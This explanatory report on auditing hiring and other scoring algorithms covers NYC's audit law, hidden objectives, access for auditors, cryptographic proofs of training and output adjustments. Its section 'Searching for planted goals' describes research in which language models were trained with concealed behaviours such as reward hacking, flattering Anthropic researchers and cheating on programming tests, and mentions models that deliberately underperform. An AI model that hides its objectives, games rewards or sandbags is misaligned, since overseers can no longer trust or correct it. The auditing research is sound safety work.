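For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. The students found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Two employers could use the same model, and only one might need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

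Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. Some auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. As a hypothetical example, if 60 of 100 audited tools passed, and employers published every pass but only one in ten failures, the public would see 60 passes and four failures. About 94% of the published audits would be favourable, although 40% of the tools had failed. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers had published selectively, but their evidence is consistent with it.

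For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year gathering every audit they could find, and their larger collection held 116 audits from 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, a less favorable result than the earlier finding. The two findings are closer than they seem, because an audit with every required category contains 23 ratios, so many audits can include a low ratio even if few ratios are low.

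Gerchick and colleagues were more troubled by the data behind the ratios. The law lets auditors use "test data" if there are too few real records, and the city has set no standard for test data. About a sixth of the reports relied on it. Some auditors had invented applicants and scored them with a random number generator, so the results contained no information about the tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted separate reports on HireVue products, but these seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Readers usually could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit.

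Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the omission could matter. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

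s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

The lower limit is the ratio if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the ratio if it selected them all. Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 known applicants from one group, the highest selection rate for any group was 45%, and 50 applicants did not state their group. The published ratio would be 40/45, or 0.89, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.59 or as high as 1.33.

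By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When they assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still high enough that a bare statement that a tool "passed" is unreliable. One auditor awarded passes even in audits where this information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had recorded a failure.

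The city was not checking closely either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

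### A vendor that opened its code

Before New York's law, vendors chose what evidence of fairness to publish. Raghavan and colleagues also examined these claims in their 2019 survey of hiring vendors. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that they found limited evidence, which did not allow comparisons. If one vendor reports equal average scores and another reports that it meets the four-fifths rule, both may be right, but a buyer can't tell which product treats applicants more equally.

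The vendor pymetrics screened job applicants with short games based on neuroscience research and promised employers that the screening was fair. It went further than most vendors in 2020, when it let outside computer scientists led by Christo Wilson check whether it kept this promise. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), pymetrics employees briefed the auditors, helped them with the code and supplied the information they requested. Wilson and colleagues called this a "cooperative audit". They published their results in 2021, concluding that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated qualifications.

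Pymetrics' cooperation gave the auditors far more than black-box access, and they could check the company's procedures from the inside. But pymetrics paid for the audit, several of its employees co-authored the resulting paper, and the company had the opportunity to update its software before any sanction. Few vendors would open their code to a hostile team, and these facts do not show that the auditors were wrong. Still, a reader has to weigh them, as with any study that a company funds of its own product.

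The audit also tested only whether the screening kept pymetrics' commitments on fairness. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) explains that pymetrics trained a model for each role on the game results of that role's top performers, then scored applicants on how well they fitted this group. In effect, the target was resemblance to the people an employer already considered its best. *Can AI be Accountable?* presents the case as an example of accountability done well, which is reasonable for the fairness commitments. But the auditors did not test whether applicants who play like the current top performers go on to do the job well, or whether the employer had identified its top performers fairly.

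### What buyers don't ask

The documents might improve if buyers demanded more, but many buyers accept very little. For a study published in 2018, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 American agencies about the algorithms they used. According to a summary by Kuehnert and colleagues, the agencies consistently had no access to basic facts, such as which data the vendor had trained the system on or which features it used. Unlike these agencies, private employers usually don't have to answer to the public for their decisions, and they aren't subject to open-records requests.

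Contracts are one reason buyers don't learn more. McConvey and colleagues write that contracts in higher education generally deny the buyer access to the model's training procedures, parameters and architecture. Vendors usually justify such terms as protection for trade secrets. Source code and tuning methods can be valuable secrets, but a contract can protect them and still let the vendor name the outcome the model predicts. Buyers may not notice this if they treat everything about the model as confidential.

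Some AI tools also bypass the staff who would question the vendor. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional purchasing process. A department that accepts a free trial, for instance, may never send the vendor a questionnaire, and the city's leaders may not know the tool exists. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a state audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

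Even a buyer that receives a full answer may struggle to use it. Kuehnert and colleagues cite the same 2025 study as evidence that public employees have difficulty interpreting vendors' answers. The vendors and officials they interviewed also acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to use detailed technical disclosures. Pitt Cyber's guide for public buyers, *Procuring Public Sector AI*, warns that AI, unlike ordinary software, is opaque even to experts. Buyers often rely on certificates they recognise, such as those for information security. These show that a vendor handles its data carefully, but they do not cover what its model predicts.

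However, buyers need less expertise to assess a model's target than to answer most other questions about it. A hotel manager needs no statistics to understand that a tool predicts who will stay for a year, or to doubt whether staying for a year is the same as being good with guests.

Some buyers also have a reason not to want to know. If the hotel group asks the vendor for selection rates and learns that its ratio is 0.70, it has to stop using the tool, pay for a better one or defend the ratio, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could later obtain the answer. If it never asks, it has no such record. Wright and colleagues call this "deliberate ignorance" and show how New York's penalties encourage it. An employer that ignores the audit requirement faces a fine of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published audit with a low ratio could help plaintiffs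 or federal regulators win considerably more, so lawyers may advise an employer that publishing is the greater risk.

New York City's law adds to the difficulty by placing the duty on the employer instead of the vendor. Wright and colleagues note that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. The employer's auditor typically gets no direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of its software, so even an employer that wants a thorough audit needs the vendor's consent.

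A small buyer has little power to insist on this alone, but many buyers together have more. Vendors already fill in the GovAI Coalition's form to reach its members, and the coalition could add to its 23 questions one asking which recorded outcome the model learned to predict. A vendor could answer in a sentence without revealing any code, and an official could use even an evasive answer to decide what to ask next.

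## Can a buyer discover the objective by testing the model?

A buyer whose vendor won't name the target can try to work it out from the scores, without any special access. The buyer has the scores of the people it accepted and, eventually, its own records of what happened to them, so it can check which recorded outcome the scores track most closely. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the gap between cost and illness in much the same way.

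A buyer can test for a hidden objective only if it has recorded both the outcome it wants the model to predict and the one it suspects the model predicts instead. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy, and these included honest mistakes. If it had also recorded which claimants turned out to be dishonest, it could have checked whether the scores tracked dishonesty or only error.

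A buyer with a few hundred records will nearly always find that the scores track one outcome slightly better than another, and the difference may be due to chance. Coston offers a statistical test for this problem.

### Testing for the wrong outcome

The evaluator names at least one permissible outcome, which is a reasonable stand-in for the model's stated purpose, and an impermissible one, which the model should not be predicting. The impermissible outcome can be a protected characteristic such as race, or just the wrong thing to measure, such as chronic pain in a tool meant to diagnose depression. The model passes if it predicts the permissible outcome better than the impermissible one. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity.

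Suppose the hotel group has hired 400 people with its tool and suspects that the score predicts who will stay instead of who is good at the job. The permissible outcome is a good supervisor rating after six months, and the impermissible outcome is staying for a year. The group splits its records at random into two parts.

The group uses the first part to calibrate the score to each outcome, fitting a separate curve for each that turns a score into a probability. It might find that employees who scored 0.80 have a 60% chance of a good rating and an 80% chance of staying. Without this step, a score could look like a poor predictor of good ratings only because it was on the wrong scale.

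In the second part, the group calculates two losses for each employee, using the log loss formula from the vendor's training. Tom scored 0.80, stayed for the year and did not get a good rating. His loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for staying and −ln 0.4, or 0.92, for the rating. A colleague with the same score got a good rating but left, so her losses are −ln 0.2, or 1.61, for staying and −ln 0.6, or 0.51, for the rating. The group then subtracts one loss from the other:

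Δ = loss for the impermissible outcome − loss for the permissible outcome

Δ is −0.69 for Tom and +1.10 for his colleague. A positive Δ means the score predicted that person's rating better than it predicted whether the person stayed.

Finally, the group uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then restores the signs and adds up the ranks. The tool passes if a tool that predicted ratings no better than staying would get a total that high at most 5% of the time.

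If there are several permissible outcomes, the evaluator ranks all the losses for each person, with 1 for the best-predicted outcome. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible, the impermissible outcome would have an average rank of 2.5 if the model predicted all four equally well. The model passes if the average is further above 2.5 than chance would explain.

The 5% limit applies only to the chance of passing a model that should fail. Nothing limits how often a sound model fails, and with thirty employees almost any model would fail. A failure may therefore mean either that the model predicts the wrong outcome or that the buyer has too few records to tell. Coston advises an evaluator to gather more data first and, if the model still fails, to reconsider the choice of target. Adjusting the model until it passes would make the result meaningless.

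### Law students and defendants

Coston's first application uses records from the US Law School Admission Council. A simple model used applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year law grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible ones were gender and race.

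The model passed on gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for only 2.4%. It failed on race, which was the best predicted for 91% of people. Coston also tested a version trained to remove information about race. It failed too, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model.

The second application is to COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The scores failed on both. The table shows how well the scores ranked people on each outcome, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

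| Model | Outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Law school | First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Law school | Overall grades | 0.65 |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Law school | Race | 0.89 |
| Law school | Gender | 0.50 |
| COMPAS | Re-arrest | 0.70 |
| COMPAS | Under 25 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.68 |

The law school result on race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are white. Coston uses calibration to keep such imbalances from distorting the comparison, but calibration does not remove the problem. If the model's scores were random numbers, everyone would get a calibrated probability of 93% for being white and 50% for having above-median grades. The average log loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so random numbers would also fail the test. The AUROC of 0.89 for race is better evidence that the model's scores carry a great deal of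 information about race, because AUROC does not depend on how common an outcome is. The same kind of imbalance may have helped the model pass on gender, since most people in the data passed the bar exam, but an AUROC of 0.50 supports that result.

The result for age in the COMPAS data may have a similar explanation. Even among the quarter of defendants with the highest scores, only 31% were under 25. A buyer can reduce this distortion by measuring how much the score improves on giving everyone the average probability, then comparing the improvements.

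COMPAS narrowly failed the test on race. The probability of getting such a result by chance was 0.0255, and the limit was 0.025 because Coston had split a 5% allowance between two tests. The score would have passed if Coston had tested only race. But a pass would have shown only that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted race. Re-arrest, the permissible outcome here, is itself a doubtful measure of crime, and this test cannot reveal when the permissible outcome is a bad one.

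### People whose outcomes nobody saw

Buyers usually have outcomes only for the people they accepted. Ines scored 0.35, so the hotel group never hired her and has no supervisor's rating showing she would have been superb. The COMPAS data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the score to decide whom to release.

The missing outcomes can matter more than the recorded ones. Suppose the hotel group hires 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the tool's predictions are right for 160 of them, or 80%. The tool might be wrong about all 800 others or right about all of them, so its accuracy for the whole pool could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. In general, if a buyer sees outcomes for a share s of people, and the tool is right about a share a of those, its overall accuracy lies between

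s × a and s × a + (1 − s).

Narrowing that range requires an assumption or an experiment. A common assumption is that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features would have had the same outcomes on average. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that, under this assumption, an evaluator can estimate the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. The method gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble those usually rejected, so it needs some accepted people of every kind. It therefore doesn't work for a hotel group that never hires anyone who scores below 0.7.

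Liu, Molinari and Velez also have a result that doesn't need that assumption, provided the evaluator measures accuracy by counting errors and fairness by the difference in selection rates. For some models, they can construct an alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. This could help a rejected applicant look for a less discriminatory alternative, but the researchers are still working on applying it to real data.

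The hotel group could also experiment by hiring a few low-scoring applicants chosen at random. If it hired one in twenty of them, each would represent twenty in the calculations. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) examines decision rules with some deliberate randomness for a related reason, because a fixed rule may never produce the records needed to improve it. A hotel might accept a few unsuitable employees, but a court could not easily justify jailing or releasing people at random.

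### What a buyer can learn by submitting cases

With black-box access, the hotel group can test the model on invented applicants as well as those in its records. It could submit the same form twice, once with a career break and once without, and see how much the score changes.

Changing one feature at a time can miss the influence of a protected characteristic that other features reveal. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, found a way to measure this influence from outside. To measure the influence of sex, the auditor first applies a repair like the one Feldman and colleagues proposed, so that the other features no longer reveal it. If the typical man has six years' experience and the typical woman four, for instance, both groups' figures move towards five. The auditor then submits the altered records to the unchanged model and calculates

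influence = accuracy on the original records − accuracy on the altered records.

If accuracy falls from 78% to 70%, information about sex accounted for eight percentage points of the model's accuracy. The method does not require retraining the model, so a buyer can use it on a vendor's product. Because it alters one feature at a time, it may miss information that only a combination of features carries.

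None of this identifies the target. Suppose the hotel group suspects that the vendor trained its model to predict either who stays for a year or who passes a first-year appraisal. The two outcomes agree for 190 of the group's 200 employees, so only the other ten can help distinguish the targets. If the score fits staying better for seven of those ten, that is very weak evidence that staying is the target, because ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in three.

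Submitting more cases doesn't solve this. If the two outcomes also agreed for most people in the vendor's training data, the vendor would have got nearly the same model by training on either. The hotel group could learn the score for every possible application form and still not know which outcome the vendor had used.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a general argument against relying on tests of a model's outputs. An auditor can submit only a tiny fraction of the possible cases and has to guess which ones matter. Tests can therefore prove that a failure exists, but not that there are none. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning, and explanations inferred from outside the system often misidentify the features that caused a decision. A trainer acting in bad faith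 may be able to defeat outside testing altogether.

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need white-box and outside-the-box access. White-box access means seeing and experimenting with the model's inner workings, such as its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents and results of the vendor's own tests. Outside-the-box access is usually more useful to a buyer who wants to know the objective, because the training code has to specify which column to predict, while the parameters are a long list of numbers that do not include the target's name.

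Vendors worry that this access will expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under strict duties of confidentiality. A vendor could let auditors work on its premises. It could also give them a mock model and mock data to design tests with, then run those tests on the real model and data itself.

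*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which appeared later in 2024, defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. Black-box tests provide direct evidence about the product in use, while a document may describe an earlier version or what the vendor intended. The auditor can repeat the tests as often as necessary, and the same method works for any type of model. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the earlier one describes what a rigorous audit requires, not the minimum. A hotel group would do best to start with black-box tests, which could at least show that its tool penalises career breaks, and then ask the vendor for the name of the column.

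### Explanations aimed at a suspected conflict

Even if a vendor is willing to explain its model, the model may be too complicated for a buyer to understand. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study this problem in *Unpacking the Black Box* with a mathematical model in which one party builds a prediction algorithm and the other oversees its use but can absorb only a short description of it. The two parties' aims partly conflict. In one example, a vendor wants its medical tool to perform well on the patients in its own sample, while the hospital using it cares about its own patients, who may be older or sicker.

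The overseer first decides what a simple explanation of the algorithm must look like. The builder then chooses whatever algorithm suits it best, as long as the explanation meets that requirement. In the version that Blattner and colleagues solve, the explanation is a linear regression of the scores on a few features. The result is an algorithm with two parts:

score = (part the explanation covers, set by the overseer) + (everything else, set by the builder)

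The model reflects the overseer's preferences on the features in the explanation and the builder's preferences on the rest, so the choice of which features the explanation covers matters a great deal.

Suppose the hotel vendor's score is 0.50, plus 0.20 for a degree, minus 0.15 for a gap in the applicant's work history. Half of the men and half of the women have degrees, while 10% of the men and 30% of the women have gaps. If the hotel group can take in only one feature, the summary that captures the most variation in scores will cover degrees. That summary is accurate but omits the reason women score 0.03 lower on average. An explanation chosen to address the group's worry about sex discrimination would cover gaps instead.

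Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of explanation "agnostic" and the second "targeted". They compared the two in a simulation with real credit records, in which a lender trained a complex model on more than 500 features of over 200,000 borrowers. Left alone, the lender would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. An agnostic explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted one reduced it almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a model simple enough to explain in full narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

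This is a good argument against insisting that every model be simple. Blattner and colleagues find that full simplicity is best only if the two parties' aims differ greatly or a simple model loses little accuracy. But their overseer is better placed than most buyers, because it can impose requirements on the builder and knows what the conflict is about. In the version they solve, it also knows the statistical patterns in the data. A hospital would have had to suspect racial bias in Impact Pro to know to ask about features related to race.

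The explanations also describe the finished model instead of how the builder made it. The hotel group could use an explanation to limit the penalty for gaps without learning that the vendor had trained the tool to predict who stays for a year.

### Searching for planted goals

Researchers can measure how well auditors find a hidden objective only if somebody already knows what it is. One solution is to plant an objective in a model and ask other people to find it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, did this in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective of "reward hacking", which means getting high marks in training by exploiting flaws in how the marks are awarded. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the objective then investigated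 the model, and three found it.

The success of three of the four teams is encouraging, but they tested only one model, and the experiment can't be repeated with people who already know the answer. Other researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each test with no record of earlier ones. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The models rarely disclosed their behaviours when asked.

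An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings of texts for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

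Tools that examined the models' inner workings helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best black-box tools. One of them, meant to push a model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have. These results seem to weaken the case for white-box access, though the agent may not have been skilled enough to use the information. In one case, a tool pointed to the formatting of programming competition problems, which was closely related to the planted behaviour of cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

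Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. Another group found in 2025 that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training.

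For both a language model with a planted goal and a purchased score, an investigator who had the right hypothesis could test it fairly easily, but there are a great many possible hypotheses. The programming clue did not help an agent that did not think of cheating, and hospitals using Impact Pro had much the same problem.

In other ways the two are quite different. The most successful tools worked by getting a language model to write, but a model that predicts who will stay for a year produces only a number. It has no hidden knowledge of its target that an investigator could extract. The models with planted behaviours were also trained not to disclose them, whereas most documented hidden objectives in purchased scores went unnoticed or unmentioned. A buyer of such a score can often learn the objective from a document or an engineer, which the teams could not do.

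The experiments are more relevant to products built on another company's language model, like the hotel vendor's replacement tool. An auditor could question that tool about its reasons, or submit hundreds of varied applications written by a second model. But a 58% success rate with ten guesses would not justify certifying that the tool has no hidden preferences.

### Proving how a model was trained

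Cryptographers are working on a different approach, in which the vendor uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about the model's training without revealing anything else, including the model and the data.

The vendor first publishes a commitment to its training data and another to its finished model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the contents but also prevents the vendor from changing them later. The vendor then proves a statement of the form

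model = Train(data),

where Train is a public procedure, and the data and the model are the ones in the envelopes. The buyer learns that this procedure, applied to those data, produced that model, and does not see a single record or parameter.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) made this work for XGBoost, a popular method for the kind of tables vendors use to build scores. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Repeating the whole training process inside a proof would take too much computation, so the method instead checks that every branch in the finished trees divides the records in the best available way and that the values at the ends of the branches follow from the data. The table shows the resources needed to prove the training of 100 trees.

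| Data set | Records | Features | Time on a fast local network | Time over a slower, long-distance connection | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 19 minutes | 32 minutes | 52 GB |
| Credit card default | 30,001 | 23 | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 61 GB |
| Forest cover type | 50,000 | 54 | 53 minutes | 93 minutes | 154 GB |

These costs are already reasonable for a product that a vendor retrains once a year. The researchers used ordinary rented servers, and their simplified arithmetic changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the result convinces only the buyer who takes part in the exchange, so a vendor with 500 customers would have to repeat the process for each of them.

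Proofs for large neural networks take much more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a modest image-recognition network, and training takes many thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* therefore proves how the finished model performs and leaves out how the developer trained it. The auditor chooses a measure, and the developer commits to the model. The auditor then chooses the test cases, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. Finally, the developer proves the result.

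The proof does not cover the training process, so the time needed to produce it does not depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations, which were measured separately, so a complete proof would take longer. The auditor can choose to measure the difference in results between two groups, which would give a buyer a fairness figure that the vendor could not have made up.

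Other proofs address particular doubts about a certificate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a vendor can prove an output came from the model it committed to. A hotel group could use this to check that the model scoring its applicants is the one an auditor tested. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system for proving that a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint. Kilbertus had earlier developed a related technique that lets an outside body check a model's fairness while keeping the model and people's sensitive data private.

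A proof of training could reveal more about the objective than most vendors disclose today. In the XGBoost system, the training procedure and its main settings are public, so the buyer would learn the loss function. But the proof covers only the model the vendor kept, and the buyer would not learn from it how many others the vendor trained and rejected.

Another system, ZkAudit, lets auditors ask further questions about the committed data and get answers with proof that they were calculated correctly. If the hotel vendor said its target was staying for a year, an auditor could ask how often the label matched the employment dates in the same table. But the vendor still chooses what goes into the table. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes cases in which the provider freely chooses or forges the data, and treats this exclusion as consistent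 with other work on proofs of training.

A proof that the calculation was done correctly also cannot show that the target suits its purpose. Impact Pro's vendor could have proved that it had trained the model correctly on genuine medical costs, but hospitals would still have needed to compare the scores with how ill their patients were.

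## Can a buyer correct the model's effects by adjusting its outputs?

A buyer that finds a fault in a model usually can't retrain it or ask for the versions the vendor rejected. According to McConvey and colleagues, vendors' contracts in higher education typically let a college alter only the data it sends to the model and the scores it gets back. Researchers often recommend adjusting the scores. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, which concerns treatment for opioid addiction, describes this as often appropriate when the model can't be changed, for example because a vendor supplied it.

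### What the buyer can still change

The buyer can move the cut-off to suit its own capacity and view of which errors are worse. If it has enough of its own records, it can also rescale the scores so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance among the people it serves.

Staff can review borderline cases, such as everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.6. This helps only if they have relevant information the model doesn't use, and it doesn't catch wrong scores outside the reviewed range. The buyer can also change what happens after a score. If a college offers tutoring to people with low scores instead of refusing them places, a wrong score does less damage. McConvey and colleagues cite research suggesting that a college short of advisers may do more good by hiring more of them than by choosing more carefully which students they see.

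A buyer can also set a different cut-off for each group, but this is not always lawful. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang and colleagues write that using characteristics such as sex in predictions is accepted in medicine, and that US law allows lenders to use age in credit scores. McConvey and colleagues add that Canadian human rights frameworks permit the use of demographic data to promote equity. In US hiring, however, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests, so the hotel group should not use this option.

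Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within a month, and a nurse phones everyone who scores above 0.7. Of 500 men, 200 score 0.8, 100 score 0.5 and 200 score 0.2. Of 500 women, 65 score 0.8, 120 score 0.5 and 315 score 0.2. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both sexes, so half of the men and 35% of the women will be readmitted. The table shows what happens if the hospital lowers the cut-off for women to 0.4.

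| | Men, cut-off 0.7 | Women before, cut-off 0.7 | Women after, cut-off 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the nurse phones | 200 | 65 | 185 |
| Missed, of those who will return | 90 of 250 (36%) | 123 of 175 (70%) | 63 of 175 (36%) |
| False alarms, of those who won't return | 40 of 250 (16%) | 13 of 325 (4%) | 73 of 325 (22%) |
| Share of phoned patients who will return | 80% | 80% | 61% |

The model now misses the same share of men and women. But women get more false alarms than men, a call to a woman is less likely to be needed, and the nurse has 120 more calls to make.

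### Why the measures conflict

No choice of cut-offs would have made every row of the table equal. For any group, let p be the share who will return, v the share of phoned patients who will return, and m the share the model misses. It follows from the definitions that

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

For the men this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.64, or 16%. If two groups have the same v and m but different values of p, their false-alarm rates have to differ unless the model raises no false alarms.

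Scores that are calibrated for each group generally cannot also have equal error rates across groups with different outcome rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in 2016, and Chouldechova proved a similar result in 2017. A buyer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most for its own decision, even if the vendor says the model is "fair".

### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

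McConvey and colleagues tested how much a buyer without access to a model's internals can achieve by adjusting its outputs. They could not experiment on the Ontario college's real early-warning system, so they trained a model of the same general type on the college's data and then treated it as closed. The data were 168,550 records of students entering their first semester between 2008 and 2023. The model predicted at enrolment whether each student would complete the programme in the permitted time, so that advisers could contact those predicted not to.

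The researchers held out 42,138 records to test six published adjustment methods, most of which they had to adapt. The table shows the results of using each method to correct differences between domestic and international students. A missed student is one the model did not flag who then did not succeed. A false alarm is a successful student the model flagged. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published error rates.

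| Adjustment | Accuracy | Missed: domestic / international | False alarms: domestic / international |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 44% / 56% | 8% / 2% |
| GetFair: tunes one cut-off for everyone | 84% | 50% / 56% | 5% / 2% |
| Decoupled classifiers: rescales scores separately for each group | 84% | 44% / 56% | 8% / 2% |
| Reject option: changes borderline predictions according to group | 84% | 38% / 58% | 12% / 2% |
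| Modification with Bias Scores: reverses predictions with a high "bias score" | 84% | 44% / 55% | 8% / 2% |
| Bias Mitigation: replaces predictions that seem to depend on group | 83% | 44% / 77% | 8% / 1% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction: sets a cut-off for each group so that half are predicted to succeed | 64% | 16% / 9% | 37% / 50% |

Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions, and Modification with Bias Scores changed only 76. Group-balanced conformal prediction changed more than a third of all predictions. It brought the two groups' flag rates close together and found most of the struggling students, but it had to flag about half of all students to do so. At that rate, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The researchers chose the 50% target themselves, and a target closer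 to the college's capacity would have been less disruptive.

Modification with Bias Scores had a much larger effect when the researchers used it to correct differences by gender. It cut false alarms from 3.4% to 0.2% of successful women and from 6.9% to 0.5% of successful men, nearly closing the gap between them. But the share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. The method prevented about 1,500 false alarms, but it also stopped the model from flagging about 3,400 struggling students to advisers. Overall accuracy fell to 79%.

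McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", in which the measures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. A college that tracked only the gap in false alarms would have recorded a success.

### Corrections in the wrong direction

The reject option and Bias Mitigation were both meant to narrow the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students, but both widened it. In the researchers' setup, each method treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and changed predictions in its favour. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Bias Mitigation changed 706 predictions, all of them about international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 96%.

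"In its favour" is also a doubtful description, because a prediction of success keeps a student off the adviser's list. Struggling international students whose predictions the method changed to success lost their chance of a call.

The researchers then set both methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate. Bias Mitigation changed nothing, because its other steps also assumed that the disadvantaged group was a minority. The reject option worked much better. The model now missed 50% of struggling domestic students and 46% of struggling international students, and false alarms were nearly equal at 5% and 4%. However, it found about 280 more struggling international students and missed about 510 more struggling domestic ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the college's goals, which the software cannot determine.

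Very small groups fared badly under every method. The college's data put non-binary students, students who had not stated a gender and students with missing records into one category, with only 42 people in the test data. The published rates correspond to 18 who succeeded and 24 who did not. Before any adjustment, the model wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 and missed 7 of the 24. With the reject option, it wrongly flagged 5 and missed 10. With Modification with Bias Scores, it wrongly flagged nobody but missed 16. With so few people, a method has very little data to learn from, and a single changed prediction can move an error rate by more than five percentage points.

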